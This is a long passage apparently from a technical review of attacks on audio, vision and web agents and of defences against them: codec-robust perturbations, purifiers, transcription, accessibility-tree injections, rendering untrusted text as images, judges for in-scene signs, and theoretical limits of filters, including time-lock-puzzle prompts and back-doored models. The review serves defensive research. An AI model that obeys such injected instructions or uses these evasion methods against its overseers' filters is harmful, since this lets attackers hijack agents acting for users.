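Audio codecs save space by discarding detail that listeners are unlikely to miss. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues, 2026) recounts earlier findings that MP3 compression removed perturbations made for DeepSpeech. The most effective filter Sadasivan and colleagues tried was EnCodec, a neural-network codec. At 12 kilobits a second or less, it stopped their noise completely. At 24 kilobits a second, the noise in the original file worked half the time, but the noise in the copy recorded through the air still failed.

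Roh and colleagues then designed CodecAttack to survive compression. It alters EnCodec's internal representation of the sound instead of the waveform, so the perturbation consists mostly of detail that codecs keep. About 88% of its energy lies below 4 kHz, compared with 70% for an ordinary perturbation. The attacker needs the model's weights and prepares the recording to withstand several levels of compression by Opus, a codec common in calls and messaging. The table shows how often a recording of a routine banking request made Qwen2-Audio output the attacker's exact text, such as a transfer confirmation.

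| Codec, at 128 kilobits a second | Ordinary perturbation, also prepared for Opus | CodecAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Opus | 26% | 88% |
| MP3 | 24% | 88% |
| AAC | 0% | 2% |

Defenders therefore can't rely on compression against an attacker who expects it, and preparing for Opus also defeated MP3. The attack wasn't prepared for AAC, which may be why the AAC result looks better for the defender. On another model, Qwen2.5-Omni, the attack survived AAC 54% to 66% of the time in the same banking test, and up to 84% of the time when the attacker hid it in music.

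Strong compression still makes the attacker's job harder. With Opus at 16 kilobits a second, the success rate on Qwen2.5-Omni fell to between 23% and 48% in the tests with English speech or music. The perturbations in the table were also large, with about a quarter as much energy as the recording, whereas AudioHijack's echoes differed from a naturally echoing recording by only about one part in 800. The speech in CodecAttack's recordings remained intelligible, but a listener might well notice that something was wrong. The attacker also has to prepare the attack separately for each model, and it arrives as a digital file or over a call, so these results don't show whether it would work when played through the air.

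### Noise and smoothing

Adding weak random noise to every recording takes little computation, but an attacker can prepare for it. Sadasivan and colleagues included random noise when preparing the attack that survived playback. Noise also makes transcription less reliable. Even when it changed each sample by at most 0.01, on a scale where the loudest possible sample is 1, an average of about 21% of the words in Qwen2-Audio's transcripts differed from those for clean recordings. The results varied widely, so a few very bad transcripts may account for much of that average.

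Randomized smoothing needs far more noise. A four-second recording at 16,000 samples a second has 64,000 samples, so a change of 0.01 to each has a length of

0.01 × √64,000 ≈ 2.5.

When 99% of noisy copies agree, the certificate covers changes up to 2.33 times the noise's standard deviation. The noise would therefore need a standard deviation of about 1.1, which is more than the loudest sample the file can hold. Covering the attack that worked through the air, which used changes of up to 0.1, would require a standard deviation ten times as large. Votes are also hard to count because transcripts of different copies can differ by one unimportant word.

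### Purifying sound

AudioPure (2023) applies diffusion purification to recordings. *De-AntiFake* (2025), a study of perturbations that protect voices from cloning, reports that AudioPure achieved the best results of its time on the limited task of recognising short spoken commands. It also notes that most audio purifiers were designed for classification, including speech and speaker recognition. For an agent that has to act on a whole conversation, a purifier must preserve much more of the original sound.

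Stronger purification does more damage to a recording, so *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) runs AudioPure at its smallest step. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) proposes using a detector to adjust the strength for each recording, which could spare clean ones. But the detector might mistake an echo like AudioHijack's for ordinary sound, just as the image purifier that set its own noise level missed smooth perturbations.

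AudioPure's success on speech commands is weak evidence that it would protect a voice agent from an attacker who knows about the defense. AudioPure is based on DiffPure, an image purifier that turned out to be much less robust than it had seemed once researchers tested it with better attacks.

### Comparing two versions of a recording

WaveGuard (2021) detects adversarial perturbations by transcribing a recording, distorting it slightly, transcribing it again and comparing the two texts. Ordinary speech should give nearly the same words both times, but a perturbation that depends on exact sample values may stop working after the distortion, changing the transcript.

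Chen and colleagues adapted this check to audio-language models by comparing the probabilities of the model's next words before and after each distortion. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that an attacked recording gets a higher suspicion score than a clean one, so guessing scores 0.5. None of the four distortions they tried reached 0.6, probably because the distortions don't remove AudioHijack's echo. Hiding some of the model's audio tokens worked better, with an AUC of 0.71 to 0.85, but it still missed 21% to 36% of attacks and flagged the same share of clean recordings when the threshold was set to make the two error rates equal.

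Comparing the model's attention weights for the recording with those for the user's request gave a better signal, because AudioHijack draws attention to the recording. A simple classifier trained on these weights detected 93% of attacks, and 98% of its alarms were correct. When Chen and colleagues weakened the part of the attack that attracts attention, the detection rate fell to 69%, while the attack's success rate dropped by no more than 10 percentage points. This was a single adjustment, and a longer search might find attacks that evade the detector more often. The check also requires access to the model's internal weights, so operators can't use it for agents that access a closed model through an interface.

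### Passing on only the words

The most thorough option is to withhold the sound from the agent. A separate program transcribes the recording, a text filter checks the transcript, and the agent receives only the approved words. A perturbation aimed at the agent's audio encoder then has no effect unless it also changes the transcript. If the agent also received the sound, the attack could still reach it, just as filtering the text extracted from a document image did little when the agent could still see the image.

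Attackers can also target the transcriber, as the 2018 attacks did when they fooled the speech recognisers DeepSpeech and Kaldi. The attacker in *Sirens' Whisper* doesn't need to fool the transcriber, because the microphone has already turned the ultrasound into clear speech. Ling and colleagues sent this speech through a commercial transcription service to models that accept only text, including Grok-4. With background noise of 50 or 60 decibels, the service got only 2% to 4% of the words wrong. The transcript does make the hidden prompt visible, so a text filter may catch it and an investigator can find it later. Ling and colleagues point out that voice systems typically give users no such record before acting.

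Transcription can also fail on sound that the agent understands. Peng and colleagues considered filtering the inputs in *JALMBench* by transcribing them first, but basic speech recognition couldn't accurately transcribe the recordings with added noise or altered speed or pitch. They therefore checked only the models' replies, and the best reply filter lowered average attack success from 53.7% to 35.7%. OCR software can similarly fail on text that vision-language models can read. Using the agent's own model as the transcriber would make such failures less common, but one perturbation might then fool both the transcriber and the agent.

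An operator who gives the agent only the transcript avoids that gap, since the agent can't act on words missing from it. But a poor transcript can distort honest requests, and an attacker can make the transcript less accurate. When Sadasivan and colleagues mixed computed noise into speech, an average of 55% of the words in Qwen2-Audio's transcripts differed, compared with 21% for random noise of the same maximum strength.

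### What a transcript leaves out

Even a perfect transcript of the words omits much of what a listener would use. It doesn't show whether "Go ahead and delete it" was sincere or sarcastic. The agent shouldn't act on those words if they came from a television, but the transcript looks the same as if the user had spoken them. A transcript of the words also leaves out sounds such as a smoke alarm, a barking dog or a breaking window, which matter if the user asks what happened in a recording. When two people talk at once, a transcriber may drop one speaker or merge their words into a sentence that nobody said.

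A richer description can restore some of the lost information. *Omni-Modal LLMs Know More Than They Say* (2026) prompts a model to label each speaker by apparent gender and role, copy their exact words, and note shouting, crying, whispering and relevant sounds. This would help an agent that summarises a recording, but it doesn't reliably identify the user, since "the woman" could be any woman in the room. The model writing the description also has to process the same potentially hostile sound.

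Losing the speaker's identity is a particular problem for security. Liu and colleagues trust only the user's voice in a recording, and a transcript doesn't show which words were spoken in that voice. Their filter, CADV, separates the recording into two tracks, one for the main speaker and one for any other sound it finds. It blocks the input if the second track is loud enough, has a different voice and contains meaningful words when transcribed. It doesn't need a stored sample of the user's voice.

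CADV reduced the success rate of DolphinAttack-style ultrasound attacks from 82% to 34%, and of foreign-language instructions from 72% to 29%. It did best against another high-frequency attack, cutting the rate from 71% to 2%. False alarms depended heavily on the surroundings. CADV wrongly blocked at most 1.5% of harmless instructions in traffic, on a bus or in a park, but 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in a small meeting room with several people talking. The meeting-room rate would make a meeting assistant nearly unusable. Liu and colleagues also warn that CADV is less reliable if an attacker replays or clones the user's voice.

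### Saved recordings and live speech

Sound has a single time axis, which should make some attacks easier to remove than similar attacks on images. If a stranger interrupts a recorded lecture with an instruction, a filter can cut those seconds and leave the rest intact. A filter that could locate AudioHijack's perturbation could do the same. In one test, the attack altered only 15 seconds of a ten-minute recording and still succeeded 58% of the time. But when an attacker talks over the user, the same samples contain both voices, so cutting them also removes the user's request. To keep the request, the filter has to separate the voices, as CADV does.

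With a saved recording, the operator can wait for a slow purifier or compare several transcripts before the agent acts, but a live conversation allows much less time. Transcribing speech before passing it on already adds a noticeable delay, as Chen and colleagues note, and each further check adds more. A filter that waits for the end of a sentence delays the agent's response, while one that judges half a sentence may approve "send the report" before the speaker gives the attacker's address.

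A live voice agent also can't get new evidence about a request without asking the user to repeat it, whereas a web agent can reload a page or take another screenshot, and a robot can view a sign from a different angle. The voice agent can replay its stored samples, but they will still contain any speech that the microphone produced from ultrasound. If the agent asks the user to repeat the request, an attacker with a loudspeaker could talk over that too.

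## Changing the channel: pixels to text, and text to pixels

An operator can give a voice agent only a transcript instead of cleaning the audio. Operators can also convert what an agent sees, in either direction. A program can turn pictures into text, which removes any attack that depends on exact pixels, or turn text into pictures, which makes models less likely to obey the text.

### Reading a page without looking at it

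A browser draws a web page from code. From the same code, it also builds an accessibility tree, a structured list of the page's elements for screen readers and similar tools. Each entry gives an element's role, such as button or text box, and its label and description. In an example from *Building Browser Agents* (2025), one form field takes more than 100 lines of page code but only a few lines of the tree.

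An agent that receives only the tree doesn't process pixels, so a perturbed product photograph can't affect it. Written injections still reach it, but as text, which a text filter can check.

*Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) measures what agents lose without screenshots on WorkArena, a set of 330 workplace tasks such as filling in forms and sorting lists. The table shows the share of tasks the agents completed.

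| Model | Tree | Tree and screenshot | Page code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning effort | 55.8% | 59.7% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, large thinking budget | 45.5% | 48.5% | 56.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 45.0% | 44.8% | 39.8% |

Leaving out the screenshot lowered these models' scores by at most 4 percentage points. The three commercial models did far better with the page code than with the tree, though the code used about eight times as many tokens. The code included layout details, such as which element lies on top of another, and agents using it attempted fewer clicks that were blocked by another element.

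Forms and lists are mostly text, so WorkArena is a favourable case. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,910 short tasks with controls such as sliders and date pickers. GPT-5 mini completed 83.1% of them with the tree and a screenshot, but only 48.9% with a screenshot alone. GPT-5.4 did slightly better without the tree (83.8%) than with it (81.5%). Both conditions included the screenshot, so these figures show how much each model depends on the tree, but not how well it would work without pictures.

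### What the tree leaves out

In the simulated shop described earlier, only the photographs identified the products, so an agent with only the tree could only guess. Some drawing programs and maps paint everything onto a canvas, which the browser treats as a single element, so the tree may contain nothing about what the canvas shows. A request that depends on layout, such as "click the button under the red warning", can fail too.

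On WorkArena's 40 chart-reading tasks, GPT-5.1 at high effort completed about ten more when given the page code than when given the tree. This is probably because the code contained the charts' values, but a chart saved as a picture has no such code.

Many trees are also incomplete. *EntWorld* (2026), a benchmark of business software, reports that agents did better with the tree alone than with screenshots alone, and best with both. But it found the tree especially inadequate for old business applications, whose developers often labeled elements inconsistently or not at all. *HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026), a hospital-administration benchmark, gives agents a stable identifier for each element, which real medical-record systems typically don't expose. *Are We There Yet?* (2026) notes that the tree can also differ from the screen when a page loads content only after scrolling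 or clicking. For reasons like these, *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark that covers several operating systems, uses only screenshots in its main tests.

### The converter becomes the target

Captions can restore some of what the tree leaves out, but the program that writes them has to process the attacker's pixels. Wu, Shah and colleagues attacked a GPT-4o web agent that received screenshots and captions from an open model (*Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, 2024). The attacker could change one picture, which covered less than 5% of the page, and could shift each pixel value by up to 16/256.

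Using the captioner's weights, the attacker got the chosen text into 92% of captions, and the agent carried out the attacker's goal in 31% of tasks. Without captions, the attacker had to prepare the picture on other models, and the success rate was 10%. Adding captions therefore made the agent about three times as vulnerable to pixel attacks. Telling the agent to trust the screenshot when the caption and screenshot disagreed didn't help. An agent that received only captions would have no screenshot to compare them with.

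An attacker can also write directly into the tree. In *Not an A11y*, Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues (2026) built an Android app whose tree contained an instruction to open the phone's settings and report the build number. The instruction never appeared on the screen. In MobileRun, a framework for phone agents, the attack succeeded in 95% of runs with one open model and 65% with another. Overall, it succeeded in 16 of 20 runs with screenshots and 16 of 20 without them. The researchers suggest comparing the tree with the screen to find hidden text, but they haven't tested this.

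Converting an image to text can make a written injection more effective. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* compares how often the open model Qwen3-VL-8B obeyed commands planted in documents, such as one to add a marker to its answer. The model obeyed 71.0% of the time when given the document as text and 1.1% when given an image of the page. When given an OCR transcript of that image, it obeyed 41.8% of the time, despite the recognition errors. An operator who transcribes documents to remove perturbations may therefore need a better text filter.

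### Discrete image tokens

Some models make a similar conversion internally. A network called a tokenizer replaces each image vector with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook, much as audio codecs do. A small perturbation disappears if it doesn't change which entry is nearest, so discrete tokens might seem to offer some protection.

The evidence so far is against this. *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (2024) attacked Chameleon, a model that reads discrete image tokens, by replacing the codebook step with a smooth approximation, as BPDA does for filters. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues, 2026) tested a tokenizer called UniTok. With a budget of only 2/255, its average accuracy at classifying images fell from 84.1% to 0.0%. When a language model used UniTok to answer questions about pictures, accuracy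 fell from 66.9% to 10.0%.

Training the tokenizer to give attacked pictures nearly the same vectors as the originals raised question-answering accuracy to 45.2% on attacked pictures but lowered it to 62.5% on clean ones. The protection came from this training, since the codebook alone had provided almost none.

### Drawing text as a picture

Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026), in *Render Before Reading*, convert in the opposite direction. Their defence, Pictionary, draws the full, unaltered text of every untrusted document and tool result as black letters on a white background and gives the model that picture instead. The system prompt, the user's request and the tool descriptions remain text.

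The hypothesis is that models learn to follow instructions mainly from typed examples, while pictures appear in training as things to describe. To test this, the researchers gave six models pairs of conflicting instructions, one typed and one in a picture, such as to answer in French or in German. The models nearly always followed a single instruction, whether it was typed or in a picture. When two instructions conflicted, Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the typed one about twice as often as the one in the picture, and Kimi-K2.6 about 300 times as often.

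The researchers then tested ten models on two benchmarks. DirectInject combines four documents with 14 tool calls that the user never requested, and any call to the attacker's chosen tool counts as a success. In AgentDojo, the agent-task benchmark from earlier sections, the call must also have the correct arguments to count. The table shows the share of task and attack combinations in which at least one of seven fixed attacks worked.

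| Model | DirectInject: text | DirectInject: image | AgentDojo: text | AgentDojo: image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 75.0% | 0.0% | 29.2% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 14.3% | 0.0% | 14.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 96.4% | 58.9% | 60.8% | 22.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.4% | 7.1% | 50.8% | 12.3% |
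| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 64.3% | 32.3% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.2% | 55.4% | 83.1% | 41.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 46.4% | 90.0% | 49.2% |

Rendering never increased attack success. On DirectInject, it lowered the share of the user's questions that a model answered correctly under attack by at most 1.3 percentage points. The effect varied much more on AgentDojo, where rendering lowered the share of the user's tasks that Grok 4.3 completed under attack by 14.4 points. It raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's share by 9.7 points, apparently because some of the attacks had disrupted the format of the model's answers without rendering.

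### Attacks designed for the rendered text

Fixed attacks had made many text defences look better than they were, so Zhang and colleagues also searched for stronger ones. One program learned short additions to existing attacks, and another used a language model to write whole attacks and revise them based on the results. Seven experts also spent 144 hours looking for stronger attacks, at a cost of about $20,000. The researchers then tried every attack from all three sources on six models, using about 45 pairs of banking tasks and attacker's goals from AgentDojo. A pair counts as broken if any attack worked.

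| Model | Text | Image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 97.8% |

Rendering made a large difference for the first three models. For Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the reduction was only about one combination each. These models already resisted most typed attacks, and most of the few that succeeded also worked as pictures. Rendering barely helped Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, although it had roughly halved that model's vulnerability to the fixed attacks.

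Claude Haiku 4.5's result also depends on an unusual prompt, which told the model that it had enough information to act and shouldn't ask for clarification. With the default prompt, no attack succeeded in the reported trials, often because the model held back from payments with incomplete details. The fall from 97.6% to 9.5% is therefore good evidence about rendering, but it overstates the danger to an ordinary Haiku agent.

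### Comparison with text filters, and a version for sound

The researchers compared Pictionary with three text defences on DirectInject, using three attacks that the language-model program had found. At least one of these attacks worked in 71% to 88% of combinations on three undefended models. PromptLocate, which finds and deletes injected passages, barely reduced this rate. DataSentinel, the detector described in the first section, reduced it to between 59% and 70%, and DataFilter, which rewrites the document, reduced it to between 13% and 32%. Pictionary reduced it to 3.6% on every model. Pictionary also kept 99% to 100% of the answers to the user's questions correct, compared with 87% to 88% for DataFilter.

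The three attacks weren't designed to evade any of these defences, so all the figures are probably too favourable. Against rendering, a pool of attacks that included some designed for pictures broke 17.8% of combinations on GPT-5.4 mini. DataFilter's designers found an attack that succeeded against it 83% of the time. The two tests aren't directly comparable, but rendering seems to resist an attacker who adapts better than DataFilter does.

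Reading the untrusted text aloud with a speech program had a similar effect. On GPT-Audio mini, attack success fell from 27.3% to 1.3%, and correct answers under attack fell from 100% to 91.3%. On Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, attack success fell from 50.5% to 15.8%. Zhang and colleagues present this as evidence that changing the channel matters. They do not present it as a practical defence, because speech adds delay and limits document length.

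### Where every character matters

On a test of multi-turn customer-service tasks, rendering every tool result as an image lowered success by only 0.9 to 2.1 percentage points. On 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix problems in real software, it lowered GPT-5.4 mini's success from 66% to 56% and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 66% to 57%, while Kimi-K2.6's stayed at 65%.

To edit a file in this test, the agent often has to quote the existing code exactly, and the edit fails if it misses even one underscore. The share of Haiku's edits that failed because the quoted code didn't match rose from 0.8% to 37.4%, though Haiku could try again. When Haiku transcribed rendered AgentDojo pages, it got 99.4% of all words right but only 92.7% of items such as account numbers, amounts and web addresses. A failed edit produces an error message, but a payment to a misread account number might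 go through.

Rendering also increased the cost per task by about 26% to 55%, because providers charge more for an image of a page than for its text. Zhang and colleagues rendered every tool output because an application can't generally determine which ones an attacker controls. An operator could leave a tool's output as text if no outsider can write to it.

### Refusing and obeying are different behaviours

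Research on jailbreaks treats images as a weak point because models often comply with harmful requests in pictures that they would refuse as text. This is compatible with Pictionary's results, even though they look like the opposite. Developers mainly use text to train models to refuse harmful requests and follow instructions, so both behaviors are weaker when the words are in a picture. That makes jailbreaks easier, because they have to overcome refusal, and prompt injections harder, because they need the model to follow instructions.

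The attacks on the simulated OpenClaw assistant, described earlier, are harder to reconcile with this account because they worked far better with an image than with text alone. One difference is that those attackers supplied the image itself, whereas with Pictionary the application draws the picture, so an attacker chooses the words but not the font, position or individual pixels. The models may also have applied OpenClaw's warning about strangers' messages less strictly to pictures.

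### Which commands survive

*What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* tests rendering with three kinds of command on six models, five of which were not in the Pictionary study. Rendering made every model less likely to add a marker to its answer or put the answer in the attacker's format. But Qwen3-VL-8B obeyed a rendered command to replace its answer with a fixed phrase 78.0% of the time, down from 98.7% when the command was text. The other five models almost never obeyed this command in an image.

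When an attacker could try eight wordings, Qwen3-VL-8B became nearly as vulnerable to commands in images as to commands in text. The same was true of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for two of the three kinds of command, but GPT-5-nano remained much safer with images. Larger letters also weakened the protection, and Qwen followed the replacement command more often by over 25 percentage points. Small, coarse letters are safer, but Qwen answered ordinary questions less accurately when the text was written in them. Even at the default size, its score on questions that drew on two passages fell from 59.2 with text to 36.7 with images.

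Poor reading doesn't explain most of the protection. Gemini could copy out more than 90% of the commands in images, but it obeyed only 38% of those to add a marker and 58% of those to change the format. When the user gave permission to follow such commands, it obeyed every one.

The study also tested where Qwen stores a command by preventing the rest of the model from using the vectors at the command's position. This stopped the attack completely when the command was typed, but barely helped when it was in an image. The attack's success rate fell from 53% to 47% for one kind of image command and from 79% to 76% for another, because the vision encoder had already spread the command to other vectors from the same page. A filter that removes suspicious visual tokens after encoding may therefore leave the instruction intact, so covering the words in the picture before encoding is safer.

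### Why the protection may not last

The gap between text and images depends on how developers train models. Zhang and colleagues compared four open models before and after instruction training. In Qwen3.5-9B, this training raised attack success from 2.4% to 69.0% with text, but only from 0.0% to 4.8% with images. In the largest of the four, most of the gap existed before instruction training, so that training can't fully explain it.

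They then trained three other open models on about 12,400 harmless instructions drawn as pictures. None of the examples contained an attack, but injections in images succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often after the training. They didn't train comparison models on the same instructions as text, so some of the increase may have come from the models becoming more likely to follow instructions in general. Still, developers could unintentionally weaken Pictionary when they train agents to act on the contents of screenshots.

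Pictionary also offers no protection when the untrusted content is already an image, such as a screenshot or a scanned document. Pictionary would only have turned the attacker's words into an image, and here the attacker may control the pixels too. An operator could transcribe a scan and draw the transcript as a new image, which would discard any perturbation that hadn't fooled the transcriber. None of the studies described here tested this combination, and it would lose everything in the picture except the words.

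## What the input alone cannot settle, and the defences behind the filter

A scanned receipt shows a total, a date, an address and perhaps a signature. A filter that cleans the scan before anyone has asked a question has to preserve all of them, because the agent might need any of them.

### Filtering without knowing the task

Let A be the right answer to the user's question, X the image, and Y the filtered image. If the filter works only from the image and from random noise unrelated to the answer, then

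I(A; Y) ≤ I(A; X),

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. This is the data-processing inequality. It means that no filter can make an image more informative about the answer than it already was. A purifier that redraws a smudged digit is only guessing from its training pictures.

The inequality limits what a filter can restore, but it doesn't limit how much the filter can protect an agent or imply that filtering makes the agent less accurate. A model never uses all the information in an image, and a perturbation makes it misuse what is there. A person can still read the total on the receipt after the attack, so that information is still in the image. The purifier DC-4 discarded information from every shop page and still made the agent far more accurate under attack.

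A filter that has to serve every possible question must let more information through than one that knows the task. Suppose a page has 20 unrelated fields, each with 1,024 equally likely values, which is 10 bits per field. A filter that doesn't know the task has to pass on all 200 bits, enough for a 25-character command. If the filter knows the user wants only the total, which is one of those fields, it can pass on just 10 bits. An attacker who controls the page can then choose a false total, but can't send the agent an instruction.

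Telling the filter the task therefore helps a great deal against hijacking but much less against false answers. The tests of purifiers showed that the attack and the evidence tend to occupy the same part of the image, so a filter that keeps only the relevant part may keep the attack too. The filter also has to find the total, which takes a model that can read receipts, and an attacker can target that model. Some tasks can't be narrowed in advance, because if the user asks whether anything on an invoice looks odd, almost every mark on the page could matter.

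### Signs that an agent should obey

Even a filter that has access to the agent's task may be unable to determine whether the agent should obey a sign. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem trust boundary confusion. In its examples, the words "TURN RIGHT" direct a car around a roadblock in one scene and off a cliff in another.

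The researchers tested seven models as agents that edit images or control a household robot. Each test combined a picture, a user's request and a line of text in the picture. Some lines were helpful, such as copyright notices and a warning that a microwave was out of use. Others were misleading instructions to make a harmful edit, make a different edit or do an unrelated task. The researchers built 2,500 combinations for image editing and evaluated 250 of them. For the robot, they built 400 and evaluated 100. They counted an agent as following the text if its plan was closer to the goal in the text than to the user's goal.

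Most of the models could read over 80% of the lines, but the lines often had no effect on their plans. GPT-5 followed only 3.7% of the helpful lines and none of the misleading ones, so it would look extremely secure in a test that contained only attacks.

The table shows how an image-editing agent based on GPT-4o responded under different defences. The stronger wording combined a command to ignore earlier instructions with a false claim that the agent's task was complete.

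| Defence | Plain wording: misleading followed | Plain wording: helpful followed | Stronger wording: misleading followed | Stronger wording: helpful followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 55.9% | 28.7% | 53.3% |
| OCR | 2.0% | 34.0% | 2.0% | 29.0% |
| Transcription by a vision-language model | 2.4% | 70.7% | 6.0% | 74.3% |
| Removal of all instructions | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Transcription and a judge | 1.1% | 99.0% | 0.7% | 86.0% |

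Removing every instruction stopped all the attacks but also made the agent ignore all the warnings. The best results came from Chang and colleagues' own method, which calls the model three times. The first call transcribes any text or symbols that might be instructions. The second uses the transcript, the user's request and rules for that kind of work to judge whether the text is helpful or misleading. The third plans the actions.

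Both added calls are necessary. Transcription alone raised the share of misleading lines that Gemini 2.5 Pro followed from 5.5% to 36.0%. Transcribing documents similarly made written injections more effective in the tests described earlier. A judge alone made the model ignore nearly everything. With both, it followed 0.7% of the misleading lines and all of the helpful ones.

These results show that knowing the task can resolve much of the ambiguity. But the helpful and misleading lines in the main tests contained different kinds of requests, so the judge could often sort them by content. It couldn't check who had written them. If a stranger adds a false copyright notice to someone's photograph, the picture looks like one of the study's helpful examples. A mistake can also be serious, because when the judge approves a sign, the agent receives the sign's instruction instead of the user's.

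Sometimes the rest of the picture exposes a false sign. In a drone example, an attacker put the words "Safe to land" on a roof where people were standing, and the judge noticed the people. A fake "Road closed" sign on an open road may come with no such clue, so the vehicle would need to check another source, such as a traffic service.

The judge did much worse against perturbations, which contain nothing to transcribe. When the attacker had the model's weights and a perturbation budget of 16/255, the attack on an agent based on Qwen2.5-VL succeeded 94% of the time without the judge and 56% of the time with it. JPEG compression alone cut the success rate to 3.6%, or to 8.0% when the researchers had prepared the perturbation to change little under compression. They didn't optimise the attack through the compression itself, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

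### Why detection is nearly as hard as the original problem

Detectors of perturbations have a poor record, even though refusing a suspicious image seems easier than answering correctly despite the attack. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors and found ways around all of them. Many of the detectors missed attacks even when the attacker didn't know which one was in use.

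*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a mathematical reason to be suspicious of detectors. Suppose a detector labels a clean image x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every image within a perturbation of size ε. Anyone with this detector can build a classifier that correctly labels every image within ε/2 of x without rejecting any.

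The classifier receives an attacked image x̂, which is within ε/2 of the unknown original x. If the detector accepts x̂, the classifier uses its label. Otherwise it searches all the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts. At least one exists, because x itself is among them. If the search finds some other accepted image x′, then

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε,

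where d is the distance between two images. The detector never gives an image within ε of x a wrong label, so the label of x′ must be correct.

The search would take impossibly long with a neural network, so nobody can use this classifier in practice. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a good detector, but it does provide a way to check claims about detectors. Current evidence suggests that a lack of training data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does, so it would be surprising if a slow classifier far outperformed the best fast ones.

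Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied a classifier far better than any known at the time. One had a reported robust accuracy of 75% on small photographs against changes with a Euclidean length of 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a length of 1.45, but the best known classifier at the time had only 30%. Most of the 14 detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks.

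The check needs a measure of distance that obeys the inequality above. The number of adjoining pixels in a patch doesn't obey it, so the theorem doesn't cover signs, pop-ups or other visible patches of unknown position. It can cover a perturbation inside one known photograph on a page, because the distance can be measured on that photograph alone. An operator offered a detector for perturbations of 8/255 can compare its claimed accuracy with that of the best robust model at 4/255 on the same task. If the detector's accuracy is much higher, the most likely explanation is a weak test.

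### Prompts that a weaker filter can't recognise

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger result for text. For some models, there are harmful prompts that get past every filter that runs much faster than the model. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are cryptographic puzzles that are quick to make but take a long, fixed number of steps to solve, even with many computers.

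The standard puzzle uses repeated squaring. Its maker multiplies two large secret primes to get n, picks a number r, and asks for

r^(2^t) mod n,

the remainder when n divides r^(2^t). Without the primes, the only known method is to square t times in a row. With them, the maker can replace the exponent by its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1), where p and q are the primes. As a toy example, take p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10. An outsider starts with 2 and squares ten times. The maker divides 2^10 = 1,024 by 60, gets a remainder of 4, and computes 2^4 = 16. Both get the same answer, but if t were a trillion, only the maker could get it quickly.

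The attacker uses the puzzle's answer as a key to encrypt a harmful request. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits, which the attacker hides in an innocent-looking prompt. A program that writes ordinary prompts makes many random choices, such as whether to begin with "Hi" or "Hello", and the attacker uses the bits to determine those choices. The resulting prompts are practically indistinguishable from the program's usual ones. The model recovers the bits from the wording, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and obeys it. A filter without time for t squarings cannot solve the puzzle, so it cannot detect the request.

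No normal model behaves like this, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is contrived. They prove that filtering can't work for every model, not that it fails for a particular one. Their proof also requires the filter to be much faster than the model. Two further theorems cover slower filters, but they assume the model has a key to decrypt the attacker's messages, which amounts to a deliberate back door. An operator who downloads a model from an unknown developer has more reason to worry about such a back door than one who trusts the developer.

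The proofs concern prompts made of tokens, but a similar construction for images seems possible. The lowest bit of each colour value in a photograph is often close to random. A 224×224 photograph has 150,528 such bits, enough to hide nearly 19 kilobytes of data. An image filter could destroy this data by rounding the pixel values, with little visible effect. Ball and colleagues' theorem about filters that rewrite prompts covers only rewriting that leaves a suitable hidden watermark intact. Re-encoding may therefore give image filters an advantage over text filters, though an attacker could hide the bits in coarser features.

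The more practical concern is that the filter may be less capable than the model. The same weakness arises without any cryptography when OCR software that can't read skewed text screens input for an agent that can. A filter as capable as the agent would close this gap, but it would cost about as much to run and could itself be hijacked. Part of the defence therefore has to be in the agent or the system around it.

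### Image encoders trained on attacked pictures

One option is to train the vision encoder to ignore perturbations. The usual method is adversarial training, which for an encoder can take the form

minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖f_θ(x + δ) − f₀(x)‖² ].

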